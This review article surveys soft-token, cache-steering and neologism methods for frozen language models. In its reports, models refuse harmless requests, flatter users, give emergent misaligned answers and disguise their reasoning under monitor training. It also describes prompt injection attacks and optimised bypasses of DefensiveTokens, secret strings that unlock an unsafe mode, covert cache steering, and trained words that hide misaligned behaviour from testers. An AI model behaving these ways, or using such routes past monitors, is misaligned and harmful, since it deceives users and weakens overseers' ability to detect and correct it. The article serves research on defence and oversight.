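Single tokens worked about as well as the instructions they replaced. On Qwen3-8B, 92.0 percent of answers showed the wanted behaviour with a token and 91.7 percent with an instruction. Replacing an instruction as short as "Answer in Spanish" saves very little, so the more interesting question is whether separately trained tokens can work together.

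### A token that means "and"

To request a short answer in Spanish, the operator places three soft tokens after the question: the Spanish token, a trained "and" token, and the token for 10 to 50 words. Radevski's group trained the "and" token last, on pairs of behaviours, with both the model and the behaviour tokens frozen, so it could learn to join behaviours but not to alter them.

Four behaviours were left out of this second stage: answering in German, in title case, in 70 to 90 words, and in three sentences. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every request, averaged over all orders of the requests. "New" means the combination includes at least one of those four behaviours.

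| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Joined by the trained "and" token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
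| Trained "and" token plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

The "and" token was not trained on the new behaviours, though each has a steering token of its own. These behaviours are also harder to combine, since even written instructions, which need no training, drop from 90.7 to 71.8 percent on the same pairs. So the fairest measure of success is the lead over instructions, which is about five points with either two or three behaviours. That lead is good evidence that the "and" token learned something general. Zhang's combined soft prompts needed no joining token, but each of Zhang's benchmarks tested mainly one skill, whereas here every answer has to satisfy all the requests at once.

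However, the lead appears mostly in Qwen models. In the five models from other families, tokens and instructions scored within three points of each other on new combinations. This may be because a Qwen model wrote the training answers. In all five, using tokens and instructions together scored higher than using either alone. On three behaviours, it raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score from 40.2 percent with instructions alone to 52.9 percent.

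The tokens become less reliable when a request combines more behaviours. With three behaviours, Qwen3-8B's accuracy differed by more than 20 points, on average, between the best and worst token orders. When Radevski and colleagues added a fourth behaviour, a fixed data format, on Qwen3-14B, the difference grew to 60 points. The tokens scored 53.5 percent with four behaviours, compared with 64.4 percent for instructions.

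They also report that penalising similarity between the "and" token and the behaviour tokens was critical, but their tests on Qwen3-4B are less clear. The penalty helped a great deal when the "and" token started from the embedding of the word "and". When the token started from zero, as in the main experiments, the chosen penalty weight improved results by about two points, but a smaller and a larger weight both did worse than no penalty.

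The near-total failure of activation steering is weak evidence against the method in general. Radevski's group added all the vectors at one layer, with a strength they had chosen for single behaviours, and the model produced broken text. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites work in which such vectors combined successfully at suitable layers and strengths.

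### Five vectors against hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. For *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained five soft tokens that make a frozen model disregard such instructions. They propose that the provider release these DefensiveTokens with the model and let each developer decide when to put them before the input.

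The loss is simple:

loss = −ln p(y | t, x)

Here t is the five trained embeddings, x is the input (the user's instruction and the data), and y is the target answer. Half of the 51,000 training examples were ordinary, and the other half had an injected instruction in the data. In both halves, y was the undefended model's own answer to the input without any injection. Training on answers from another source would also have taught the tokens that source's style, changing the model's ordinary answers. Training took one hour on four A100 processors.

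The table gives percentages averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Usefulness is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. The other rows show how often the attack worked. The written reminder tells the model not to follow instructions in the data. The last column gives results for a defence that fine-tunes all the weights.

| Test | No defence | Written reminder | DefensiveTokens | Fine-tuning |
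|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 29.8 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 28.1 |
| TaskTracker, 31,000 examples | 27.0 | 27.2 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| SEP, 9,100 examples | 79.6 | 73.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| InjecAgent, use of tools | 26.6 | 33.3 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Optimised attacks | 95.2 | 97.9 | 48.8 | 28.8 |

Five vectors stopped attacks written in advance nearly as well as retraining the whole model did, while the reminder hardly helped. Optimised attacks were much harder to stop. A program with access to the weights and the DefensiveTokens searched for text that would defeat the defence, and it succeeded about half the time. Chen and colleagues also make clear that the tokens protect well-meaning users from hostile data and do not defend a system against hostile users.

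DefensiveTokens only work well at the start of the input. When Chen's group trained five for the end instead, Llama 3.1 8B's usefulness dropped from 28.5 to 5.1 percent. Steering tokens sit at the end without doing such damage, possibly because they are smaller. They start as averages of ordinary word embeddings, whereas DefensiveTokens start from random numbers and end up more than a hundred times as large as a word's embedding.

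### Ignoring too much

A model can avoid obeying an injected sentence by treating it as data or by acting as if it weren't there. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes the two. Suppose a user asks for all the universities named in a document, and an attacker has inserted a question about which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the attacker. If it instead lists the universities and includes Stanford, it has correctly treated the question as part of the document, but if it leaves Stanford out, it has ignored some of the text.

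On Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens cut the share of insertions the model obeyed from 49.1 to 1.9 percent, but raised the share it ignored from 7.7 to 53.7 percent. SecAlign, a defence that changes the weights, did better on both measures, with 0.7 percent obeyed and 26.1 percent ignored. The training data probably explain part of the rise in ignored insertions. The target answer comes from the clean input, so training pushes DefensiveTokens to make the model answer as though the inserted text didn't exist, which in a translation means leaving out a sentence.

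Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, found that the tokens can also make a model overlook the user's own words. In one version of SEP, the extra question is part of the trusted instruction, so the model should answer it. Llama 3.1 8B did so 91.3 percent of the time without protection and 55.3 percent with DefensiveTokens. The loss of usefulness is therefore much larger than the 0.1 points in Chen's table suggest, at least for tasks where every part of the input matters. On TensorTrust, a collection of human-written attacks, the tokens reduced the attack success rate only from 68.9 to 36.5 percent.

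DefensiveTokens come before the whole input and don't mark which text to distrust. In *LTBD*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead trained four soft tokens to mark the beginning and end of the user's instruction and of the outside data. On Llama 3.1 8B, 33.8 percent of SEP's attacks succeeded when all four tokens were at the front, and 3.4 percent when they were at the boundaries. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the boundaries, because only 2.8 percent succeeded against DefensiveTokens, which are also at the front. Against Zhao's complete method, 2.0 percent succeeded. Zhao and colleagues measured usefulness much as Chen's group did, so it remains unclear whether boundary tokens make the model ignore less text.

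Penman's own method marks only the untrusted passage, using small trained networks to adjust the frozen model's internal vectors at those positions. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B answered 89.3 percent of the trusted questions, and 4.4 percent of the TensorTrust attacks succeeded. The networks have far more parameters than five soft tokens, with 49 million for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. An optimised attack on that model succeeded in 72 percent of cases, and in 14 percent after further training against such attacks.

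### Changing the cache without training

Two other methods steer a frozen model through its cache but train nothing. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, wanted small models to reason step by step. They ran each model on pairs of prompts, one with worked solutions and one with bare answers, and averaged the differences between the keys and values at the last token. For a new question, the operator fills the cache as usual and then changes its last entry once, at every layer:

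new key = old key + c_k × average key difference

new value = old value + c_v × average value difference

The coefficients c_k and c_v set the strength. In one small Llama model, a c_k of about 0.3 and a c_v of about 6 worked best. By the attention formula, changing only the entry's value vector moves a head's output by the entry's share of attention × c_v × the difference. If the entry gets a tenth of the attention and c_v is 6, the output moves by 0.6 times the difference.

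The gains were uneven. The 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 83.1 to 85.6 percent on school science questions but fell from 76.3 to 75.8 on GSM8K. A 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 66.2 to 73.6 percent on part of MATH and from 40.4 to 45.0 on GPQA, where prompting with "Let's think step by step" achieved the same score. The method adds almost no time per token, as Belitsky and colleagues stress, but the 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 156 to 297 tokens on average.

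They searched for suitable coefficients for each model and benchmark. Keys seem to need particular care. In a related experiment in *Knowledge Packs* (2026), adding full-strength differences to the keys reduced coherence to 27 percent. Changing only the values worked as well in the middle third of the layers as in all layers.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, add new entries instead of altering an old one. Their group, led from Yale and separate from Liu's at Google DeepMind, starts with a written text, such as a description of a personality or a checklist for physics problems. The frozen model computes keys and values from this text, and the operator inserts them only at layers where the model's queries match them well, which a calibration run determines beforehand. Compared with a written prompt, the storage needed falls by a factor of

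(all layers × prompt tokens) / (selected layers × inserted entries)

When entries are inserted in 5 of 48 layers and match the prompt's tokens in number, the saving is a factor of 48/5, or 9.6. The calculated saving reached a factor of 118 where there were also fewer inserted entries than prompt tokens.

Memory Inception did not consistently beat showing the model the text. On university physics problems, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73.9 percent alone, 75.4 with a written checklist and 76.9 with inserted entries. On applied mathematics, it scored 60.8, 67.3 and 63.8 under the same three conditions. When the desired style changed mid-conversation, the inserted entries produced the new style more strongly than a prompt given at the start, but the judged quality of the answers fell from 8.54 to 7.75.

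Nobody has compared all four methods on the same task, but the results suggest when training is worthwhile. A written instruction is already enough to make a model answer in Spanish, and a trained token adds little unless several requests have to be combined. Training makes a large difference for resisting injected instructions, where a written reminder barely works. However, each model needs a separate training run. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for instance, describes a project that trained DefensiveTokens for its own fine-tuned Llama. The untrained methods don't need this training run, but they still need calibration.

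### Who holds the switch

With DefensiveTokens, the provider makes the protection and the developer of each application decides whether to use it. An attacker who controls only a web page can't remove the tokens. Hermon and colleagues offer an argument for leaving the choice to the developer. A system should drop a suspicious passage when the probability that it is an attack exceeds

cost of losing a harmless passage / (cost of losing a harmless passage + cost of a successful attack)

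If an attack and a lost passage do equal harm, as they might in a translation service, the threshold is 50 percent. For an agent that can send money, an attack might do 99 times as much harm as a lost passage, and the threshold is 1 percent. No fixed defence suits both. The person who sets the switch may also not be the one harmed. A developer who prefers fuller answers might leave the defence off in an email assistant, and the user would suffer if it leaked private messages.

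If a developer forgets to add DefensiveTokens, the model works as it did before, with no protection and no error message. The developer also doesn't always know in time that a request needs them. For example, an agent may start with a trusted request and open an unknown web page ten steps later. DefensiveTokens belong at the start of the input, so adding them at that point means recomputing the whole cache. Penman's marks avoid this problem because the operator can apply them to the web page when it arrives. It would be safer to attach DefensiveTokens by default and have someone record any decision to leave them out.

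Leaving out DefensiveTokens returns the ordinary model, but some other switches can turn on unsafe behaviour. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to have three modes, one of them unsafe. The server selects a mode by adding a secret string to instructions that users don't see. Because the unsafe behaviour is in the weights, a leaked string could be enough to bring it out. *Safe Transformer* (2026) builds an explicit safety setting into the model and acknowledges that anyone able to set it by hand can also bypass safety, so a deployed system would need access controls.

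Hidden steering can also work against the user. Inserted cache entries don't appear in the conversation, so an operator could use them to push a product or a political view without anyone noticing. Memory Inception recommends telling operators about such steering, restricting access to the entries, logging their use, and having a person review sensitive ones. Logging is easier for this method than for trained tokens because the log can include the source text of the entries, which a reviewer can read. A log for a DefensiveToken can record only which file was used and how it performed in tests.

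## Neologism learning and the problem of reading trained tokens

One way to make trained vectors easier to interpret is to use them as words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and models divide up the world differently, so existing words fit many of a model's concepts badly. They propose inventing new words, or neologisms, that people can use in ordinary sentences and discuss with the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained such words and then asked the model what they meant.

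### One new word in a frozen model

The developer adds a token to a frozen model's vocabulary and initialises its embedding with that of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single". The developer then uses the token in ordinary requests, for example "How do I get promoted?" followed by "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. Each request is paired with a preferred answer that shows the wanted behaviour and a rejected answer of the kind the model normally writes. Training changes only the new embedding. Like Radevski's steering tokens, this is a single soft token, but it is trained on pairs of answers instead of a written instruction.

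The loss is a variant of direct preference optimisation. Define an answer's gain as the log of its probability with the trained embedding minus the log of its probability with the starting embedding. Then:

loss = −ln σ(β × (gain of preferred − gain of rejected)) − ln σ(β × gain of preferred)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β sets the scale. (The printed formula has a plus sign in the comparison with the starting model, which looks like a mistake.) Before training, both gains are 0 and the loss is 2 × ln 2, or 1.39. If β is 0.2 and the gains are 2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.95. The first term alone would allow training to make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one fell further. The second term discourages this.

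If the new word isn't in the context, the model never looks up its embedding, so the output is the same as it was before the word was added. Hewitt and colleagues also don't let the model write the word. If the model could write it, the word would take a small share of probability from every other word, even in conversations that never mentioned it.

### How well the words work

Hewitt's group trained words for seven behaviours on Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, and tested them on 100 new questions. They measured how far each word moved the model from its ordinary behaviour towards that of the training answers:

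gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (training answers' score − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2, so closing 98 percent of that gap means writing about two sentences. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each word closed. Its last two columns show the results when the model's own description of the word replaced it.

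| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| A single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The new words worked well for every behaviour except long answers. Including rejected answers in the training seems to have helped, because training only to make the preferred answers likely closed only 70 percent of the gap on average. The words were sensitive to phrasing at first. On five of the behaviours, they closed 101 percent of the gap with the sentence used in training, 75 percent when other phrasings were included, and 52 percent when a request contained two new words. Training with varied phrasings raised the last two figures to 96 and 76 percent.

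It is less clear that a new word beats a good prompt. On four of five more complex concepts, such as references to islands, the new word worked about as well for Gemma as a written description, and on the fifth it worked somewhat worse. A neologism should be most useful for a concept that people can't easily describe. Hewitt's group tested one such concept, answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. With the trained word, 67 percent of Gemma's answers met this criterion, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples. When the request was for answers that were short and contained more numbers, both of which are easy to describe, the examples worked slightly better than the trained words.

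### Asking the model what its new word means

Gemma could sometimes define the new word, although training never included a definition. Hewitt's group call this self-verbalisation. When they asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma's answer described such responses as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A plausible description could still be made up, so the group tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring the behaviour again. They tested synonyms the same way. When asked for synonyms of the single-sentence word, Gemma listed "lack" among ten alternatives, and its answer wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Yet the request "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. It also cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, from 37 sentences to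 4. Hewitt's group call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that works as a synonym for models although people see no connection. Another suggested synonym, "record", left Gemma's average at 42.8, so the effect doesn't come from adding just any word to the request.

Most single-word synonyms worked poorly, and many seem to reflect the word the embedding started from more than its training. The new word trained to produce short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The one trained to produce frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", none of which had much effect.

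The long descriptions did much better, but Gemma had help writing them. It answered twelve questions about each new word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the answers into one instruction. Gemini could therefore infer a behaviour from how Gemma answered. Hewitt's group suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma overused in its answers without saying that the new word called for it.

A high score in the replacement test shows that a description can produce the measured behaviour, but the description can still be inaccurate, because quite different behaviours can get the same score. For example, the word for wrong answers was trained on answers that were factually wrong or fatally flawed, but its description told the model to give random words, broken sentences and misspellings. The description closed 127 percent of the gap because the judge counted those as wrong too.

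### Training a translator

Soft prompts with many vectors are harder to read than a single word. Looking up the nearest word for each vector revealed nothing about Zhang's maths prompt, and written instructions didn't reproduce its effect. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) therefore trained a separate model to turn soft prompts into text.

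The researchers first trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each of 539 language tasks, using a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then used LoRA to fine-tune a copy of that model, the translator, to take a soft prompt as input and write a description of its task. On 96 new tasks, they prompted the original model with the translator's descriptions and compared its answers with the correct ones using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the descriptions 0.22, so the descriptions kept about 32 percent of the performance on average. InSPEcT, an earlier method that inserts a soft prompt's activations into a request for a description, kept 13 percent.

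The 32 percent figure understates how good the translator is. The true task descriptions scored only about 0.24 in a check on the training tasks, so a perfect translation would probably have kept little more than a third. The soft prompts had presumably learned details from their examples that the task descriptions leave out. But the 0.22 score is for the best of ten translations per task, chosen on training examples, and a single translation scored 0.18.

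Some translations were wrong. The translator described a soft prompt that rates sentiment on a five-step scale as sorting posts into invitations, requests for retweets and other information. For a news classifier with four categories, it named all four but added entertainment and health.

Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that the translator learns to name a soft prompt's task but not to explain how the prompt solves it, because its training texts contain no such explanations. This seriously limits its use for oversight. If someone trained a soft prompt to make a model write good code but insert a flaw in certain cases, the translator would have learned only to label the task as writing code. Each base model also needs its own translator.

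### Tokens that make sense only in context

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) includes a small experiment that may explain some of these failures. Ten trained soft tokens made a frozen Qwen model with 2 billion parameters add or multiply a list of numbers without any instruction. The model got 86 to 100 percent of new problems exactly right, depending on the operation and the size of the numbers.

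When the experimenters asked about the tokens alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. The nearest vocabulary entry to all 40 trained vectors was the same musical symbol, whether they stood for addition or multiplication. But when the tokens came before numbers, as in training, the model could often describe them. When asked for the task prompt of the addition tokens followed by 53 and 93, it replied with a question about the sum of the two numbers and gave the correct answer, 146.

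So a reader who examines soft tokens in isolation may conclude that they are meaningless when they aren't. The experiment provides examples but no success rate. The method also has an obvious weakness, because the tokens make the model perform the task as well, and its description could come from the calculation it has begun. Even when tokens worked well, the model could describe them badly. The tokens for adding one-digit numbers worked 96 percent of the time, but the model often described them as a request to continue a sequence.

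This method also requires knowing what kind of input the tokens belong with, which is easy for a developer but harder for an inspector who finds an unlabelled file.

The paper's main experiments, on finding objects in images, suggest that much is lost when soft tokens are turned into text, even with the right context. The model described each image with the soft tokens present, and a summary of those descriptions then served as a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 14.7 for the soft tokens. But the same procedure without soft tokens reached 12.2, so the tokens added only 0.3 points to the written prompt's score. After transfer to a newer model, the soft tokens did better than the written prompt on 18 of 20 datasets.

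### A trained word and its English label

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found that a trained word and its supposed English equivalent affect a frozen model differently, which suggests that the two don't mean the same thing.

Africa and Holmes start from inoculation prompting, a way of fine-tuning on data that contain bad behaviour. Every bad example comes with a system prompt that asks for the behaviour, such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." The model links the behaviour to the prompt and shows less of it when the prompt is absent. The weakness is that any user can type the prompt. Africa and Holmes replaced it with a new word. They kept the model frozen and trained the word's embedding on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the behaviour and one without. They then fine-tuned the model with this word as the system prompt and deleted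 the embedding afterwards.

Before the fine-tuning, they measured how far each label shifted the frozen model from a safe answer towards a reckless answer to the same request. The English labels raised the log of the ratio of the reckless answer's probability to the safe answer's by 4 to 14, which multiplies the ratio by at least 55. The trained words raised the log ratio by 0.6 to 1.6 on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, a factor of about two to five, and did not raise it on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. On a third model, OLMo, every one-word system prompt raised it by a similar amount, so the effect was not specific to the trained word.

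Yet the frozen models could use the same words to recognise reckless answers with at least 93 percent accuracy. A trained word can evidently help a model recognise a behaviour without making the model behave that way. The comparison with the English label isn't quite fair, because the label is a full-sentence instruction and the new word was used alone. A single English word such as "recklessness" would be a better match.

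The models' own descriptions were a poor guide to these words. Africa and Holmes collected 90 one-word answers from each model about what the sports word meant. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though "risky", "careless" and "negligence" also appeared. Gemma's were "understand", "lied" and "succeed". OLMo mostly answered "entity" and "object", probably because the word's embedding started as a copy of the one for "thing" and stayed close to it.

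After fine-tuning, typed text was an even poorer substitute for the trained word. With the English label in the system prompt, 32 percent of Qwen's answers to a set of general questions were misaligned after one form of ordinary inoculation, but only 0.1 percent were after inoculation with the trained word. The behaviour returned when Africa and Holmes put the word's embedding back, but none of the synonyms the models had suggested restored much of it. A tester limited to typing prompts could easily have wrongly concluded that the behaviour was gone.

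Access to the weights helped more on Gemma than on Qwen. An automated search found system prompts that made 70.5 percent of Gemma's sports answers believable dangerous advice, but the best prompt for Qwen reached only 4 percent. The method also failed to contain two other behaviours, harassment and agreeing with users' wrong answers. The hidden behaviour is in the fine-tuned weights and the trained word triggers it, so this case differs from a module that changes behaviour on its own.

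### When the reasoning is in vectors

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of cheating or deception, often with the help of another model. Safety researchers worry that this check will disappear if models do more of their reasoning in latent vectors, which can hold far more information than tokens. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 can carry at most log2(50,257), or about 15.6 bits, whereas a vector of 768 numbers takes up 24,576 bits at 32-bit precision.

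Current systems may be far from the worst case, since they don't use all that capacity. The 16 latents in Coda-Forno's replication, for instance, were nearly redundant. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record, because models sometimes rely on a hint without mentioning it. Still, it often works as a check, so losing it would matter, and the translation methods above can't yet replace it.

Another reply is that overseers don't need to read the reasoning if they can detect the behaviour they are worried about. They can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input, or a decoder that turns latents back into written steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared these approaches on models that reason in text and in latents.

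Ferreira's group gave each model questions with and without a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is 1020". A model counted as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to predict whether the model had relied on it. The hints were correct answers, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by checking whether the model's answer matched the hint. To get enough cases of reliance, they fine-tuned the models to use hints.

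All three models came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One wrote out its reasoning, and the other two reasoned in latents. Of those two, one was trained with CODI, which aligns latent reasoning with written reasoning at a single point, and the other with SIM-CoT, which also trains a decoder to reconstruct each written step from a latent. The table gives the probability that a monitor ranks a case where the model relied on a hint above one where it did not, so a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. The figures for familiar tests are calculated from the scores on new tests and the reported changes.

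| Model and monitor | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Questions, familiar | Questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, text monitor | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI, latents as words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
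| SIM-CoT, latents as words | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT, trained decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Probes on the answer's tokens were the most consistent monitors on familiar tests, and they worked about as well for latent reasoning as for written reasoning. The "latents as words" method uses the model's own output layer to convert each latent into its most likely words. This nearly closed the gap to written reasoning in mathematics but added nothing on common-sense questions. The trained decoder did little better than a monitor that saw only the answer. On common-sense questions, it wrote much the same phrase about "people" for every latent.

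Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written. In mathematics, written reasoning revealed reliance on a hint because the answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79 percent of the cases where the model relied on one, compared with 4 percent of the others. Reading the reasoning helped much less on common-sense questions, because a model can make up plausible support for almost any answer.

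This is good news for one narrow behaviour, but probes are not a general replacement for readable reasoning. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas a person reading written reasoning may notice a problem that nobody expected. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar material. The SIM-CoT probe was barely better than guessing on the new set of questions. None of these models had any incentive to hide what they were doing. Ferreira's group cite work in which training against a monitor taught models to disguise their written reasoning, and other work in which attacks on internal vectors fooled probes.

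The results apply only indirectly to modules, because CODI and SIM-CoT train the model's own weights to reason in latents. A coprocessor or MemGen leaves the base model frozen, which could make monitoring easier, because a tester can label the cases where adding the module changes the answer and train a probe on them. But if a developer used the probe's score to train the module, the training would reward latents that the probe misses. Ferreira and colleagues suggest building monitoring into the design from the start, by reserving some latents for direct supervision or mixing latents with written steps, but they haven't tested either idea.

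## Cache patching: fine-tuned behaviour in a model whose weights never changed

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but part of its effect reaches the answer through the cache. With its new weights, the model stores different keys and values for the prompt than the original model would. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) tested how much of a trained behaviour these entries carry by copying the cache of a fine-tuned model into its unmodified base, and the base's cache into the fine-tuned model. If the base then shows the trained behaviour, the cache is enough to produce it. If the fine-tuned model loses the behaviour, it had depended on its own cache.

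### Copying a cache between two models

Loos and Eberle trained 12 LoRA adapters, one per behaviour, for each of the base models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. LoRA doesn't change a model's architecture or vocabulary, so the caches of the base and fine-tuned models have the same shape. Copying a cache between two identical models would change nothing, so any effect must come from the fine-tuning. Most of Qwen3.5's layers keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of a key and value for each token, so Loos and Eberle copied the summary in those layers.

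One model, the source, supplies the cache, and the other, the target, writes the answer. The experiment used three extents of patching:

- Prompt without its last token: the target processes the last prompt token itself and adds its own entries from there on.
- Whole prompt: the source also supplies the entry for the last prompt token, although the target still chooses the first word of the answer.
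- Prompt and answer: the target chooses every word, but the source processes each word too and supplies its cache entry.

The prompt includes the system prompt, the user's question and the chat template (the markers that separate the speakers). When the patch covers the answer too, both models have to run until the answer is finished. The other two extents are closer to a saved soft prompt, because the source model doesn't have to run once the answer begins.

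Each behaviour had 43 to 150 test prompts, and the target answered each prompt 20 times. Programs checked the conventions and capabilities, for example by comparing an extracted record with the correct one. A judge model rated the dispositions.

### What moved with the cache

Conventions and dispositions mostly moved with the cache, while capabilities mostly did not.

| Kind of behaviour | Behaviours | Base with the fine-tuned model's cache | Fine-tuned model with the base's cache |
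|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German, writing in lower case, refusing harmless requests, showing reasoning when told to give only the answer | Generally adopted them | Mostly lost them |
| Dispositions | Misalignment after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice; agreeing with false claims | Adopted them to a substantial degree, usually only with the whole prompt or more | Mostly lost them, though agreement with false claims needed a larger patch |
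| Capabilities | Extracting records in a house format, parsing sentences into labelled trees, transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian | Generally failed, with partial success on pronunciation | Mostly kept them, except the first two when the patch covered the answer |

The misalignment results are the most relevant to safety. Training on bad medical advice made Qwen2.5 give harmful or malicious answers to open-ended questions outside medicine, an effect called emergent misalignment. The judge classed 7.2 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned. It classed none of the base model's answers as misaligned when the model ran on its own, but 4.8 percent when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer. At rates this low, the exact proportion of the effect that transferred is uncertain.

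There were exceptions, such as writing in lower case, which transferred only partly to Qwen2.5 and levelled off at about 48 percent of answers. Llama kept showing its reasoning whichever cache it had, probably because its base model already did so fairly often. The models fine-tuned to parse sentences seemed to lose that ability when given the base model's cache for prompt and answer, but this was partly because they got stuck in repetition in 17 to 41 percent of their answers. Otherwise, patching had little effect on the coherence of the answers.

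Loos and Eberle conclude that, for the behaviours that transfer, LoRA may act like learned steering written into the prompt's cache entries, activating something the base model can already do. This fits the behaviours they chose, since a written instruction can produce all four conventions in an unmodified model, whereas the record format's key names and codes appeared only in the training data. But the experiment therefore compared familiar behaviours with unfamiliar ones as much as conventions with capabilities.

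### A few positions carry most of the change

To find out which entries matter, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time. They gave the target an answer that the source had already written and compared its probabilities for each next token with those of the two unpatched models:

score = distance from base / (distance from fine-tuned model + distance from base)

Each distance is the KL divergence averaged over the tokens of the answer. A score of 0 means the patched model predicts exactly like the base, and 1 means it predicts exactly like the fine-tuned model. If the distance is 0.3 from the base and 0.1 from the fine-tuned model, the score is 0.75.

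Patching the fine-tuned cache into the Qwen2.5 base raised the score in sudden steps at a few tokens. For German, lower case, visible reasoning and two of the three kinds of misalignment, much of the rise came within the system prompt, at some template markers and at the tokens that spell "Qwen". Extending the patch through the user's question mostly made little difference. The markers between the question and the answer then added another step, which was large for the dispositions. The last prompt token mattered most, which explains why the misalignment results differed so much between patches with and without it.

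Because these tokens are the same in every training example, fine-tuning can store a behaviour in their cache entries, which the model will attend to whatever the user asks.

Position also affects how closely these cache entries resemble soft tokens. A cache entry depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the entries for a fixed system prompt are the same for every user. A developer could save them from the fine-tuned model and load them into the base model, where they would work like the trained entries in prefix tuning. Entries at the markers after the question depend on the question, so they are more like latents from a coprocessor. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests, and for conventions and dispositions nearly all of the change came at the markers after the question. So in some models a fixed prefix can hold part of a fine-tuned behaviour, while in others the behaviour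 depends on entries the fine-tuned model must compute for each question.

The score is an imperfect measure of behaviour because it also changes when a patched model moves away from both unpatched models. It measures the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, and these may shift without the model ever writing a German sentence. In these experiments, however, the score generally agreed with the tests in which the models wrote their own answers.

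### Heavier training moves the behaviour into the weights

All the results above come from LoRA with a fairly low learning rate, 0.00001. Loos and Eberle also varied how they trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German, patching the cache for every prompt token except the last. With LoRA, the fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German 78 to 97 percent of the time at every learning rate. But the fine-tuned model's dependence on its own cache disappeared as the learning rate rose. When given the base model's cache, the fine-tuned model gave almost no German answers at the original rate, 64 percent at ten times that rate and 86 percent at twenty times.

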